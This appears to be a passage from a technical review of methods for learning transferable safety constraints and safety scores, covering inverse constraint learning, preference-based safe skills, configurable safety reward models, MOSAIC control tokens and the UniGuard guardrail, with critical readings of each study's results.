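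The lemma also requires each expert to take every possible action at least some of the time, so an expert who never walks into a wall does not meet this condition. The lemma therefore suits a budget, where using less in one place can offset using a little more in another, but not a strict prohibition.

Kim and colleagues call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems", because a constraint only has to be right in the places where a policy has a reason to go. Their weaker guarantee assumes that the training tasks and the new tasks are independent draws from the same distribution. If ε is the permitted error per step, N the number of candidate constraints and δ the permitted chance of failure, the inequality in their proof amounts to

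K ≥ 2 · ln(2N/δ) / ε²

where K is the number of training tasks. With that many tasks, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that training finds a constraint which works well on average over new tasks. The average cost under the true constraint exceeds the experts' by at most (ε̄ + 3ε)T, and the average task reward falls short of theirs by at most 2εT.

With 1,000 candidate constraints, an error of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, K is about 2,100 tasks. Even then, the theorem allows an average excess cost of 0.3 per step, where the maximum cost is 1. Bounds of this kind are usually loose, so far fewer tasks may be enough in practice. But the guarantee covers only the average, so a policy could be safe on most new tasks and dangerous on a few. It also does not apply to tasks from a different distribution or to a rule that changes.

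### Ten goals in one maze

Kim and colleagues tested the multi-task version on the ant in a simulated maze. The ant can pass through the walls but incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside one. Each of the ten tasks has a different goal in the rightmost column, and the ant starts from the top or bottom left. The learner received the goals and the experts' paths but never interacted with the true maze.

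A constraint learned from one task contained so many false walls that it would have prevented the ant from completing more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them also failed, as did taking the highest of the ten scores in each cell. If only two of the ten experts cross an open cell, the constraints learned from the other eight may all mark it as a wall, which gives an average of 0.8. A single constraint trained on all the data approximately recovered the maze, and the policies matched the experts in task performance and safety.

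The comparison does not test an obvious way to combine the separate constraints, which is to count a cell as a wall only if all ten constraints mark it as one. That rule would remove most of the false walls, but it could also remove a real wall that some of the policies never tried to cross. Without this test, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from joint training and how much from better pooling of the evidence.

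Kim and colleagues gave the learner expert data for all ten tasks. The experiment therefore shows that one constraint can fit ten tasks at once, but it doesn't test the claim about new ones. A simple test would be to train on nine goals and send the ant to the tenth. A harder test would send it from the middle of the maze back to the left, because all ten tasks run from left to right.

### New robots, objects and goals

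Other researchers have tested transfer directly by freezing a learned constraint and training a new policy with it. Anwar and colleagues learned their constraint from a single task and limited false prohibitions by penalising every restriction the demonstrations didn't require. Their ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point but was not allowed to go more than 3 units backwards. They then applied the constraint to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point-shaped robot that earned reward for moving in a large circle.

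Both new robots reached expert-level reward while respecting the boundary. Constraints from two comparison methods, a plain classifier and an adaptation of imitation learning, also produced no violations, so violation counts alone would not distinguish the methods. However, the comparison constraints forbade too much, and robots trained with them earned even less than robots that ignored the boundary, whose episodes ended as soon as they crossed it.

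The point robot has no legs, so most of the 113 numbers that describe the ant's state don't apply to it. For this test, Anwar and colleagues used the ant's demonstrations to train a new constraint on horizontal position alone. The constraint needed no data from the point robot, but the researchers had already chosen the two numbers on which the rule could depend. The test with the disabled ant is better evidence that a constraint can ignore irrelevant inputs, because the disabled ant has the same state variables as the original.

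Two later studies tested this method on harder problems, and it did less well. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, simulated a robot that carries an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. They collected 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then trained policies for new objects and new start and goal positions. Anwar and colleagues' method worked about as well as several alternatives when the positions resembled the demonstrations, but its success rate fell sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues' method reached success rates of up to 89.1% and beat the next best method by up to 72%.

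Their method doesn't need to know the task reward in advance. It first infers an overall reward r from the demonstrations and then splits it:

r = r_task + r_constraint

The task reward may depend only on features that the researchers choose, such as the positions of the tray and the goal. Among such rewards, the method looks for the one whose policy comes closest to the behaviour under the overall reward. The rest of the overall reward becomes the constraint. For a new task, the developer supplies a new task reward, keeps the constraint and sets its limit at the highest cost in any demonstration.

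Jang and colleagues attribute the older method's failure to entanglement between the constraint and the task. In a separate set of 100 simulated reaching tasks, they measured the correlation between the learned constraint scores and the true task reward. It was close to zero for their method and much higher for the others, whose constraints still contained parts of the old task. This explanation fits the results with new objects, but how well their own method separates the constraint from the task depends on the choice of features. If the task features include tray position and the real safety rule is to keep the tray away from an edge, the method could mistake the rule for part of the task.

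Jang and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm. The arm learned the constraint from 16 demonstrations with a bar, then carried a T-shaped object without tilting it far. In another trial, it moved a tool along a new curved wall while keeping the right distance. These trials show that the method can work outside a simulator, but the paper reports no success rates for them.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, point out that earlier tests of learned constraints used very simple rules, such as a limit on a single coordinate. On an irregular obstacle made of two ellipses, Anwar and colleagues' method recovered the shape less accurately than Peng and Billard's and marked some of the expert's own positions as forbidden. In a test with a velocity limit, policies trained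 on the constraint learned by Anwar and colleagues' method broke the limit on 28.1% of steps, compared with 3.5% for Peng and Billard's, although the older method's results varied widely between runs.

Peng and Billard treat every state in a demonstration as safe and every state on a more rewarding trajectory as unlabelled. If an unlabelled state is farther than a set distance from all the demonstrated ones, they count it as forbidden. A classifier then learns the boundary from the safe and forbidden examples. This avoids labelling the expert's own states as forbidden, but a short distance forbids almost everything the expert didn't visit, and a long one may miss real hazards.

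To test transfer, they taught a robot to avoid four cups and then changed its starting points and goals. It still avoided the cups, but the paper illustrates this with pictures and gives no numerical results. The robot, the cups and their positions stayed the same, so this was an easier test than transferring to a new robot body or object.

In a different three-dimensional task with tall cylinders, the method marked between 94% and almost 100% of the forbidden space as forbidden, but more than half of the space it marked was safe. The policies rarely hit anything, with fewer than 1% of their steps unsafe, but the robot could not reach a new goal inside one of the falsely forbidden areas. Developers who want a reusable constraint should therefore measure both kinds of error across the whole space, including places where the robot never goes during the training task.

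### Recombining goals and dynamics

The more recent *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) tests held-out combinations, but for whole rewards rather than safety constraints. It separates a robot's goal, such as running forwards, from its dynamics, such as which of its legs work. Training covers every goal and every type of dynamics but leaves out some pairings. For the simulated ant, 44 pairings supply complete expert trajectories, and the remaining 12 serve as targets.

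One network turns each state into a vector that should reflect only the dynamics, and another does the same for the goal. The reward for a state s is

φ_dynamics(s) · z_dynamics + φ_goal(s) · z_goal

where each φ is one network's vector, and each z is the average vector of experts with the same dynamics or the same goal at the same phase of the task. For a new pairing, z_dynamics can come from one set of experts and z_goal from another.

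Across four simulated robots, policies trained on this reward earned 93% to 97% of the expert's return on the target pairings. When Gui and colleagues replaced the two networks with a single one, the ant's share fell from 93% to 27%, so the separation matters within their design. The separation is incomplete, though, because a small classifier could still identify the goal from the dynamics vector 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

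The method also needs some expert data from each target pairing. In the main experiments, training included 20% of the states from one expert trajectory per pairing. The table shows results with fewer of these states on the HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, as shares of the expert's return. PCIL is an earlier method that doesn't separate goals from dynamics.

| Target expert's states used in training | ConTraIRL | PCIL |
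|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.03 |

At 20%, even PCIL came close to the expert, so the sample states account for much of the main result. Without them, neither method worked. ConTraIRL therefore makes better use than PCIL of a few sample states from a new situation, but it has to train on them first.

ConTraIRL also does not produce a safety score that a developer could move to another system. In another experiment, a simulated robot fed a person, gave them a drink or scratched an itch while avoiding a pillar. The pillar's position counted as part of the dynamics. ConTraIRL completed 62% of the tasks with new pairings of pillar position and goal, twice as many as the next best method. Avoiding the pillar was part of the task, but Gui and colleagues report only returns and completed tasks, not how often the robot hit it.

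## Extracting shared safety criteria from mixed preferences

Developers without expert demonstrations may still have comparisons from many users who wanted different things. If those users all avoided the same dangers, their choices reflect a shared safety rule, even though nobody labelled it. Lin and Brown study how to transfer that rule to a new task.

They write each user's reward as

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

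Here, s is the situation, a is the action, and z is what the user wants. The shared safety component, r_share, is the penalty of −K for unsafe actions. The comparisons are grouped by user, but the data don't include what each user wanted or whether safety decided a choice. The new task has its own reward, which ignores safety.

### What one reward model learns from everybody

The simplest approach is to fit an ordinary reward model to all the comparisons and add its score to the new task's reward. Lin and Brown's first theorem gives a condition under which this score puts safety first. If a trajectory has L steps and no user's own reward for a step is larger than R in either direction, the penalty must satisfy

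K > 2LR

Suppose a trajectory has 10 steps and the user's reward for each step is between −1 and 1. In the worst case, a user dislikes every step of a safe trajectory, which totals −10, and likes every step of an unsafe one, which totals 10 minus at least one penalty K. The user still prefers the safe trajectory if K is more than 20. Every user then prefers the safe trajectory in any pair of one safe and one unsafe trajectory, and a reward model trained on unlimited data scores all safe trajectories above all unsafe ones.

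The experiments don't meet this condition. Lin and Brown set K to 10, because larger penalties made it hard for the simulated agents to explore, and they compared segments of 16 or 64 steps. In two of the environments the task reward is between 0 and 1 per step, so the total task rewards of two segments can differ by up to 16 in the first and 64 in the second. Either difference could outweigh the penalty for a single unsafe step, although a segment with several unsafe steps incurs several penalties. The evidence that the method is safe therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

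A single reward model also has to merge the users' goals. With unlimited data, it ranks trajectories by their Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly chosen user prefers the trajectory to a randomly chosen alternative. A group that supplies most of the comparisons therefore has most of the influence.

In the invented example below, 80% of the comparisons come from users who prefer that a robot go left, then the middle, then right. The other 20% come from users with the opposite order. Everyone rejects an unsafe shortcut. The scores for the three safe routes best fit these proportions under the Bradley-Terry formula, and the shortcut's score of −3 is an assumption.

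| Route | Learned score | Reward on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.97 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Right | −0.97 | 1 |
| Unsafe shortcut to the right | −3 | 2 |

Lin and Brown combine the two columns as

(1 − ω) · new task reward + ω · learned score

At equal weights, the robot goes left and ignores its new task. It takes the shortcut if ω is below 0.33, and the safe route to the right only if ω is between 0.33 and 0.34. With equal amounts of data from the two groups, the three safe routes would all have a learned score of 0, and any ω between 0.25 and 1 would work. The imbalance has almost eliminated the range of usable weights, even though the reward model still ranks the unsafe route last.

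Their second theorem gives a point at which one group's ranking takes over completely. That happens if the group's share of the comparisons exceeds

(T − 1) / (N + T)

where T is the number of trajectories. To find N, take each pair of trajectories on which users disagree and count how many others the group ranks between them; N is the smallest such count. In the example T is 4 and N is 0, so the threshold is 75%, and the larger group is above it. The formula describes a worst case. With only two groups and opposite preferences, any share above half would be enough here, whereas for 100 trajectories and an N of 0 the formula asks for 99%. A developer shouldn't take a share below the threshold as a sign that the learned score is neutral between users.

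### Inferring what each user wants

Distinguishing between users would avoid this averaging. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a latent variable, a short list of unobserved numbers that represents a user's preferences. An encoder network takes several comparisons from one user and outputs a bell-shaped distribution of likely values for the list. The reward model takes a value z from this distribution as an extra input, so it can score the same response high for one user and low for another.

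Training adjusts both networks to maximise

log-probability of the user's choices given z − KL(encoder's distribution, prior)

The prior is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the user. The first term favours values of z that explain the user's choices. The second term keeps those values close to the prior, so a value drawn from the prior is likely to represent a plausible user. Barreto and colleagues fit a new list of weights for each new user, whereas here the encoder calculates z from the comparisons without further training. The encoder needs several comparisons from the same person.

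The separation worked well in simple cases. In a synthetic language dataset, two users agreed on their favourite and least favourite pets but disagreed about the two in between. On the pairs they disagreed about, an ordinary reward model reached 63% accuracy and variational preference learning reached 100%. In a second dataset, one user preferred helpful answers and the other honest ones, as measured by GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. Variational preference learning raised accuracy from 50% to 75% with a small language model, and from 47% to 76% with a 7-billion-parameter one. With four such users, the small model improved only from 53% to 61%.

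Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all the UltraFeedback users agreed, to test how well the model handled disagreement. A rule that every user shares would show up mainly in the removed pairs, so the results provide little evidence about safety.

They also found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z, which made it harder to train one policy for all users. To fix this, they replaced the raw reward of a state with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

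### Choosing among safe skills

Lin and Brown use the latent variable to train policies that behave as the various users would like, not to isolate the safety component. The new task determines which of these policies is used.

The encoder turns each set of 16 comparisons from one user into a vector z of four numbers. A policy that takes z as an input then learns to behave as a user with that z would prefer. Each value of z produces a different behaviour, which Lin and Brown call a skill. They freeze the skills and train a second, high-level policy using only the new task's reward. At every step, the high-level policy maps the current state to a z, and the skill for that z determines the action.

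If one user wants a robot to go left and another wants it to go right, but both want it to avoid a glass shelf, the skills learned from each user's preferences should both avoid the shelf. A robot that can only switch between these two skills should then also avoid the shelf on the way to a new destination. Nobody has to choose how to weigh safety against the task.

The method has two versions. Safe-VPL learns a reward for each z, then trains the skills on it using additional recordings of behaviour. Safe-CPL trains the skills directly on the comparisons with contrastive preference learning, which scores a trajectory by the probability a policy gives to its actions. Training the encoder and the skills together was unstable, so Lin and Brown first train the encoder with a reward model, then discard the reward model and train the skills.

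The high-level policy could still pick a z unlike that of any real user, and the resulting skill might be unsafe. A penalty therefore keeps its choices near the prior, and a hard limit keeps each number in z within three standard deviations of the average. A heavier penalty made the agents safer but lowered their task reward, and the results changed little over a wide range of settings.

Lin and Brown prove that any sequence of skills is safe if each skill is optimal under its own learned reward. The proof assumes that safety is a property of single steps, so a chain of safe steps is safe. Each skill must also behave well from whatever state the previous one ends in. For example, if a simulated car switches skills at high speed, the next skill must brake in time, even if the users it was learned from always drive slowly.

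For imperfect skills, the expected number of violations is at most

mδ / K

where m is the number of skills in the sequence and δ is the largest shortfall of any skill from its optimum. With a penalty of 10, a shortfall of 0.5 and 100 switches, the bound is five violations. Because the high-level policy can switch at every step, m can be as large as the number of steps, and the bound is then weak.

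In this analysis, the encoder's mistakes affect task performance more than safety. If 10% of the comparisons assigned to one kind of user came from others, the learned reward still orders any two of 100 trajectories correctly when they are at least 12 places apart in that user's ranking. The misplaced comparisons don't weaken the preference for safe trajectories, because all users share it.

### Results in six simulated environments

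In the first three environments, a ball has to reach a target while avoiding six hazard areas, run between two walls, or circle a point without crossing the walls. In the others, a simulated ant, swimmer or two-legged runner has to move in a given direction without exceeding a speed limit. Programs simulated users who had different goals, such as the four corners of a square or two target speeds, but the same safety penalty. The new tasks used other locations, speeds or directions, and their average also included the goals that the users had compared.

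The table gives averages over the six environments when the new policy learned only from recorded behaviour. A task reward of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches an "oracle" that had access to the true safety penalty. The safety cost is relative to a policy trained on the task reward alone.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Plus a reward learned from mixed preferences, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
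| Skills, Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Plus a reward learned from safety-only preferences | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A policy that ignores safety gets more task reward than the oracle because breaking a speed limit or cutting through a wall often increases that reward. The skills removed about 97% of that policy's safety cost and kept more of the task reward than adding the mixed reward did.

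The two methods that add a learned reward are trained similarly, but for one of them the simulated users chose between trajectories on safety alone. That method had the lowest cost of any that learned from preferences, and its task reward was higher than that of either skill method. Adding a learned safety score to a new task's reward therefore worked in these environments, but failed when the score also included the users' goals.

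A developer who can still choose how to collect the data should probably ask a separate question about safety, as Safe RLHF does. The skills are more useful for existing data that already mixes safety and task preferences. Safety-only labels averaged 1.04, but much of that comes from the swimmer environment, where they scored 1.34. The other five environments average 0.98, so the overall average isn't good evidence that safety-only labels beat knowing the true penalty. When policies could gather new experience on the new task, safety-only labels and Safe-VPL scored the same, with 0.95 for reward and 0.02 for cost.

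The results also varied widely between environments, which the averages don't show. On running and circling, adding the mixed reward worked at least as well as the skills, with no violations and a higher task reward. The skills' advantage came largely from the runner, where adding the mixed reward gave a task reward of only 0.44, compared with 0.96 for Safe-VPL.

The skills were least safe in the environment with hazard areas, where Safe-VPL had a cost of 0.17 and Safe-CPL had 0.07. Adding the mixed reward gave 0.10, and using safety-only labels gave 0.02. This is the only environment where the hazards move between episodes. The others have fixed walls or a single speed limit, which are easier for a skill to learn. With so few environments, the difference could have another cause, but it is a reason for caution about safety rules that depend on the surroundings.

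### Uneven, noisy and scarce data

To test the effect of imbalance, Lin and Brown gave one group of simulated users ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. That group supplied 91% of the data in environments with two groups and 77% in those with four. The figures for the mixed reward are averages over ten weights from 0.1 to 1.

| Method | Reward, equal data | Cost, equal data | Reward, uneven data | Cost, uneven data |
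|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the mixed reward | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The average for the mixed reward includes weights that a developer would reject after seeing the results, so the table understates how well this method would do with careful tuning. The results for individual tasks are more informative. With a weight of 0.9 on the learned reward, policies stayed safe on every task but did well only on those that resembled the larger group's goals. With a weight of 0.1, they earned high rewards at a high safety cost on many tasks. The worked example with the three routes has the same pattern.

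Imbalance had some effect on the skills. Safe-CPL's cost on the runner rose from 0.03 to 0.14, while Safe-VPL's stayed at 0.01 or less.

As Lin and Brown randomly flipped a larger share of the preference labels, safety costs rose while task rewards hardly changed. Using fewer comparisons had a similar effect. A developer who tracked only the task reward could therefore miss a loss of safety.

Safety also got worse when each user's set contained fewer comparisons, with the total number held fixed. With a small set, z may describe individual trajectories instead of the user. If a set contains only pairs of unsafe trajectories, the encoder can treat the less dangerous one as something the user wants, and the corresponding skill then learns to imitate it. A larger set is more likely to include a safe alternative that the user preferred. Barreto and colleagues' bound favours more raters over more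 comparisons from each, but this method needs enough comparisons per person to distinguish behaviour the person wants from behaviour they chose only because the alternative was worse.

In the main experiments, every simulated user judged the same pairs of trajectories, which would be unusual in practice. When each user judged different pairs, Safe-CPL's average cost rose from 0.02 to 0.10. Safe-VPL's rose only from 0.02 to 0.03, but it also used the extra recordings. Without them, and with all users judging the same pairs, its cost was 0.04 and its task reward fell from 0.94 to 0.88. Safe-CPL is therefore the better choice when comparisons are the only data and users have judged the same pairs. Lin and Brown did not test Safe-VPL without the recordings on users who had judged different pairs.

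### A toy language task

Lin and Brown also tried the idea on text. The only prompt is a request to talk about a kind of pet, and the agent chooses between two ready-made responses about birds, dogs or cats. Some responses end with a harmful statement, such as encouragement to abuse animals. One simulated user supplied 80% of the 5,000 comparisons, and another, who ranked the animals in the reverse order, supplied the other 20%. Both always rejected the harmful response. The two new tasks reward other rankings of the animals.

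| Method | Task reward | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Plus the mixed reward, with a weight of 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Skills | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Adding the mixed reward with a weight of 0.75 was safe but did worse on the task than the skills. The skills chose no harmful responses, but their task reward was 0.20 lower than that of the policy that ignored safety.

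Most of this loss was probably unavoidable. Half of the test pairs contain one harmful response. If the task ranks that response higher in half of those pairs, a safe agent must choose the lower-ranked response in a quarter of all pairs. It can then earn a reward of at most 0.75, which is what the skills achieved.

The two users' opposite rankings also made the test easier. For any two animals, one of the users agrees with the new task, so the high-level policy only has to work out which user to follow. Real chatbots write their own responses, and the harm in them is rarely a separate sentence at the end. The experiment shows that the method can run on text, but gives little idea of how well it would work for a language model.

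### What the new task and the users must share with the data

The skills have to cover the new task. In every environment with new goals, those goals lay between ones that users had already compared, such as a speed between two known speeds or a location between the corners. The runner had no new goals, because its test used the same two directions as the comparisons. If users have only asked a robot to move around a room, no sequence of the resulting skills will let it pick up a cup, so it may stay safe but fail the task.

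The robots, their physics and the safety rules also stayed the same between the comparisons and the new tasks, so the experiments test transfer to new goals but not to changed safety rules. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

All the labels came from programs that applied the same safety penalty. Lin and Brown say it remains an open question whether people's choices contain such a shared rule. Users of language models may disagree about what is unsafe. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who compare ways of combining safety labels from demographically diverse annotators, point out that there is no clear ground truth for what a language model should do.

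Even users who agree on what is dangerous may tolerate different amounts of it. If three users accept total costs of 1, 2 and 10 over a trajectory, the only limit all of them enforce is 10. Lin and Brown accept this as a more general definition of a shared rule, but it means the shared limit is always that of the most tolerant user.

The argument that safe skills stay safe in combination also fails when the limit applies to total cost. In a two-step task, suppose one skill incurs a cost of 1 on the first step only, and another incurs the same cost on the second step only. Each skill respects a total limit of 1, but a policy that uses the first skill and then the other reaches 2. Making the high-level policy keep each skill for longer reduces the problem but leaves the policy less flexible on the new task.

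Finally, the method produces safe behaviour but no safety score, so a developer can't tell how dangerous a given action is or raise the weight on safety for a riskier setting. If a speed limit were lowered, the skills would still follow the old one, and the developer would have to collect new comparisons and retrain the skills.

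## Safety scores under new rules, attacks and input formats

Developers of language models constantly have to adapt to new safety rules, because a response that suits one product may break the rules of another. They also have to score unfamiliar kinds of input, such as logs of an agent's actions, and some users try to get harmful answers past the scoring. Any of these changes can lead to harmful content being scored as safe or harmless content as unsafe, and a policy trained on false alarms learns to refuse needlessly.

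Many studies combine the two errors in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe responses that the model flags). An F1 of 80% can mean that a model flags every unsafe response but a third of its flags are false alarms, or that it raises no false alarms but misses a third of the unsafe responses.

### A reward model that reads the rules

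The most direct way to handle changing rules is to include them in the reward model's input. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande et al., ICML 2026) does this with the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM). CSRM takes as input a conversation, the chatbot's last response and a configuration, which lists categories and describes what each one allows and forbids. One configuration, for a game developer, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for an Arab publisher of children's books, forbids any mention of alcoholic drinks.

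CSRM is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is

s = log [P(safe) / P(unsafe)]

so a score of 0 means that the model finds the two answers equally likely.

If every training example comes with the same rules, a model can do well without using them. Jiang and colleagues therefore vary the rules while leaving the conversations unchanged. For each conversation, a reasoning model invents one rule that the response breaks and one that it doesn't. A program then drops some of the original rules at random and may add either of the invented ones. The response is labeled "unsafe" if it breaks any rule in the new set. Dropping rules, which the developers of the safety classifier Llama Guard had already done, can only change labels from unsafe to safe. Adding an invented rule can make a safe response unsafe. For example, a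 harmless recipe for pork stew becomes unsafe under a ban on pork.

A second kind of variation teaches the model about degrees of strictness. A language model lists the violations within a category, sorts them by severity, and writes descriptions that forbid only the worst one, the two worst, and so on. These descriptions sometimes fail to follow the intended order, so Jiang and colleagues check each pair with a safety classifier. A pair passes if more than 95% of the responses judged unsafe under the lenient description are also judged unsafe under the strict one, based on the lower end of a confidence interval. If all of them are, 59 responses are enough to pass. But two descriptions with the same meaning would also pass, because the strict one doesn't have to rule out anything extra. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of the pairs that passed and found the intended order in 85.

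Training uses two losses. The classification loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The reward loss compares scores for the same response under the lenient and the strict description:

−log σ(s_lenient − s_strict − m)

where σ is the logistic function and m is a minimum gap. With m = 0, a response that scores 2 under the lenient rule and −1 under the strict one adds only 0.05 to the loss. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the scores the other way round, which would train the model to find responses safer under stricter rules. The trained model does the opposite, so this is presumably a misprint. A gap of zero worked best. In a version built on a 2-billion-parameter model, raising m to 1 lowered F1 on unfamiliar rules from 89.0% to 75.7%, probably because many of the description pairs differ only slightly.

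### Results on configurations absent from training

Jiang and colleagues tested CSRM on two benchmarks kept out of training. CoSApien has 200 prompts under five configurations, including those of the game developer and the publisher. DynaBench has conversations with long lists of custom rules, so a search program picked the 20 most relevant rules for CSRM to read. The calibration error in the last column measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

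| Model | F1, CoSApien | F1, DynaBench | Calibration error, CoSApien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.0% | 13.1% | 0.169 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 81.4% | 73.4% | 0.169 |
| CSRM without invented categories | 81.5% | 69.2% | 0.123 |
| CSRM | 94.6% | 75.8% | 0.076 |

Nearly all the improvement on CoSApien came from the invented categories. Without them, CSRM did no better there than the model it started from, even after training on hundreds of thousands of other safety examples. On DynaBench, the gain over the starting model was only 2.4 points, which is close to the sampling error for the 543 conversations tested.

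CSRM's confidence was also less reliable under new rules. Its calibration error was 0.017 on BeaverTails, which supplied much of the model's training data, and more than four times as high on CoSApien. A cost limit that a developer sets on familiar data may therefore let through more harmful responses, or block more harmless ones, once the rules change.

The team tested CSRM for false alarms on XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of prompts that include harmless requests with alarming wording. CSRM judges responses, so they gave it "Sure" followed by the prompt as a makeshift response. Its F1 was 94.1% on XSTest and 83.1% on OR-Bench, compared with 90.5% and 63.0% for the starting model. F1 also counts missed harms, so these figures aren't false-alarm rates, but a model that flagged most of the harmless prompts could not have scored so well.

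### Deleting, permitting and contradicting a rule

Jiang and colleagues tested how CSRM uses its configuration by changing one rule at a time, using BeaverTails responses that broke only that rule. With the rule in place, CSRM flagged 84.3% of the responses. With the rule deleted, it still flagged 71.8%, although no remaining rule was meant to cover them. When an explicit permission replaced the rule, CSRM flagged 13.5%. Developers who want to allow something should therefore write an explicit permission, because CSRM largely follows the norms of its training data when the configuration doesn't address something.

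Another test put a prohibition and a permission for the same content in one configuration. Over the 599 responses in the 13 categories, CSRM flagged 91% with only the prohibition, 2% with only the permission and 27% with both. With both, the rate varied greatly by topic, at 83% for responses about financial crime but only 9% for those that violated privacy. A company that merges two policy documents without resolving their conflicts could lose most of the protection that the stricter one gave.

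### Rules as learned tokens

A model may also follow a long list of written rules less reliably than a short one. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text of each rule with a few learned vectors, called control tokens, which go in front of the user's request as if they were words. A developer switches a rule on by inserting its tokens and off by removing them. The language model stays frozen. With five tokens per rule, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 20,500 new parameters per rule.

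The five rules cover addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, subjects that an app for minors might avoid but that mainstream chatbots discuss by default. When a request falls under an active rule, training makes a fixed refusal more likely. On other requests, training penalises the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the tokens, so the tokens should change nothing where they don't apply. The table shows the share of forbidden requests the model refused, followed by the share of other requests it refused needlessly.

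| Active rules | Written rules in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7%; 10.2% | 99.4%; 7.3% | 99.8%; 4.3% |
| 2 | 62.0%; 13.6% | 99.5%; 6.6% | 99.8%; 4.3% |
| 3 | 51.7%; 11.2% | 98.3%; 6.3% | 100%; 2.0% |
| 4 | 44.5%; 13.9% | 98.9%; 6.1% | 100%; 1.8% |

Written rules worked much worse as their number grew, though the model that read them, unlike CSRM, had no special training to follow such lists. MOSAIC refused almost everything it should have and made the fewest needless refusals. Peng and colleagues suggest that combining rules sharpens the boundary between forbidden and permitted requests. Needless refusals may instead have fallen simply because, with four of the five rules active, only one sensitive subject remains among the permitted requests, and the rest are general questions that are easy to tell apart from forbidden ones.

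These results don't show how MOSAIC handles unseen combinations of rules. Five rules can form 31 combinations, and for each number of active rules, training divides the examples evenly among all combinations of that size, so the test used combinations that the tokens had already been trained on. The nearest evidence is that rules learned separately did not combine on their own when their tokens were used together. The paper gives figures of around 50% for two rules and 33% for three, as one would expect if only one of the active rules took effect.

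MOSAIC also needs new training for new rules. The team started with two rules, froze their tokens and learned tokens for one or two more. Llama 3.1 8B still refused at least 99.4% of forbidden requests, with needless refusals between 2.1% and 2.8%. Adding a rule this way takes little training, but developers still have to collect examples for each one, whereas CSRM needs only a description. MOSAIC also produces refusals rather than safety scores, so a developer can't use it to rank two responses or train another policy.

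### The same harm in another format

A safety model that applies a rule well in familiar formats may still miss violations in an unfamiliar one. For example, an assistant can reveal private data in a chat reply or in one of the hundreds of tool calls in an agent's log. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in guardrails, the classifiers that block harmful requests or actions in a finished product. Their results are also relevant to reward models, because training a policy to use tools safely requires scoring the safety of its tool calls.

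Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a longer conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents working together. They then trained a small guardrail, with 0.6 billion parameters, using three losses. One trains it to label each version correctly. A contrastive loss pulls together the internal representations of different versions of the same case and pushes other cases away. The third adjusts the model's confidence, c, towards r, the average probability that it gives to the correct label on other versions of the case:

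0.2 · max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 · max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 95% on one version but only 60% on the others, the loss is 0.018. Swapping the two probabilities halves the loss to 0.009. The loss penalizes overconfidence more heavily because it is more dangerous when a system acts on the answer without asking a person.

Three benchmarks supplied unfamiliar inputs. ATBench contains long agent logs in a new layout, PolicyGuardBench requires judging whether an agent broke a given policy, and DynaBench has separate rules for each conversation. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

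| Guardrail | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| UniGuard | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| UniGuard without the contrastive loss | 42.58 | 37.61 | 64.42 |
| UniGuard with added policies | 66.54 | 70.26 | 75.32 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a specialist | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 |

The starting model's scores on the first two benchmarks are so low that it must have missed nearly all the violations, although it does well on ordinary prompts and responses. UniGuard kept that ability, with F1 changing by about one point or less on each of eight standard tests. The contrastive loss produced much of the gain on new formats.

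UniGuard's scores on agent logs need careful reading, because a guardrail that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.7% on a benchmark where half the cases are unsafe. Pham and colleagues don't report misses and false alarms separately, so it is hard to tell how often UniGuard would interrupt an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

The added policies came from PolicyGuardBench's training set. They raised the score on that benchmark by 5.5 points and on the other two by less than half a point, so learning more policies of one kind helped little with unfamiliar logs or other kinds of rules. The pattern is stronger in PolicyGuard-4B, which gets the best result on the benchmark it was designed for, but almost none of that skill carries over to ATBench.

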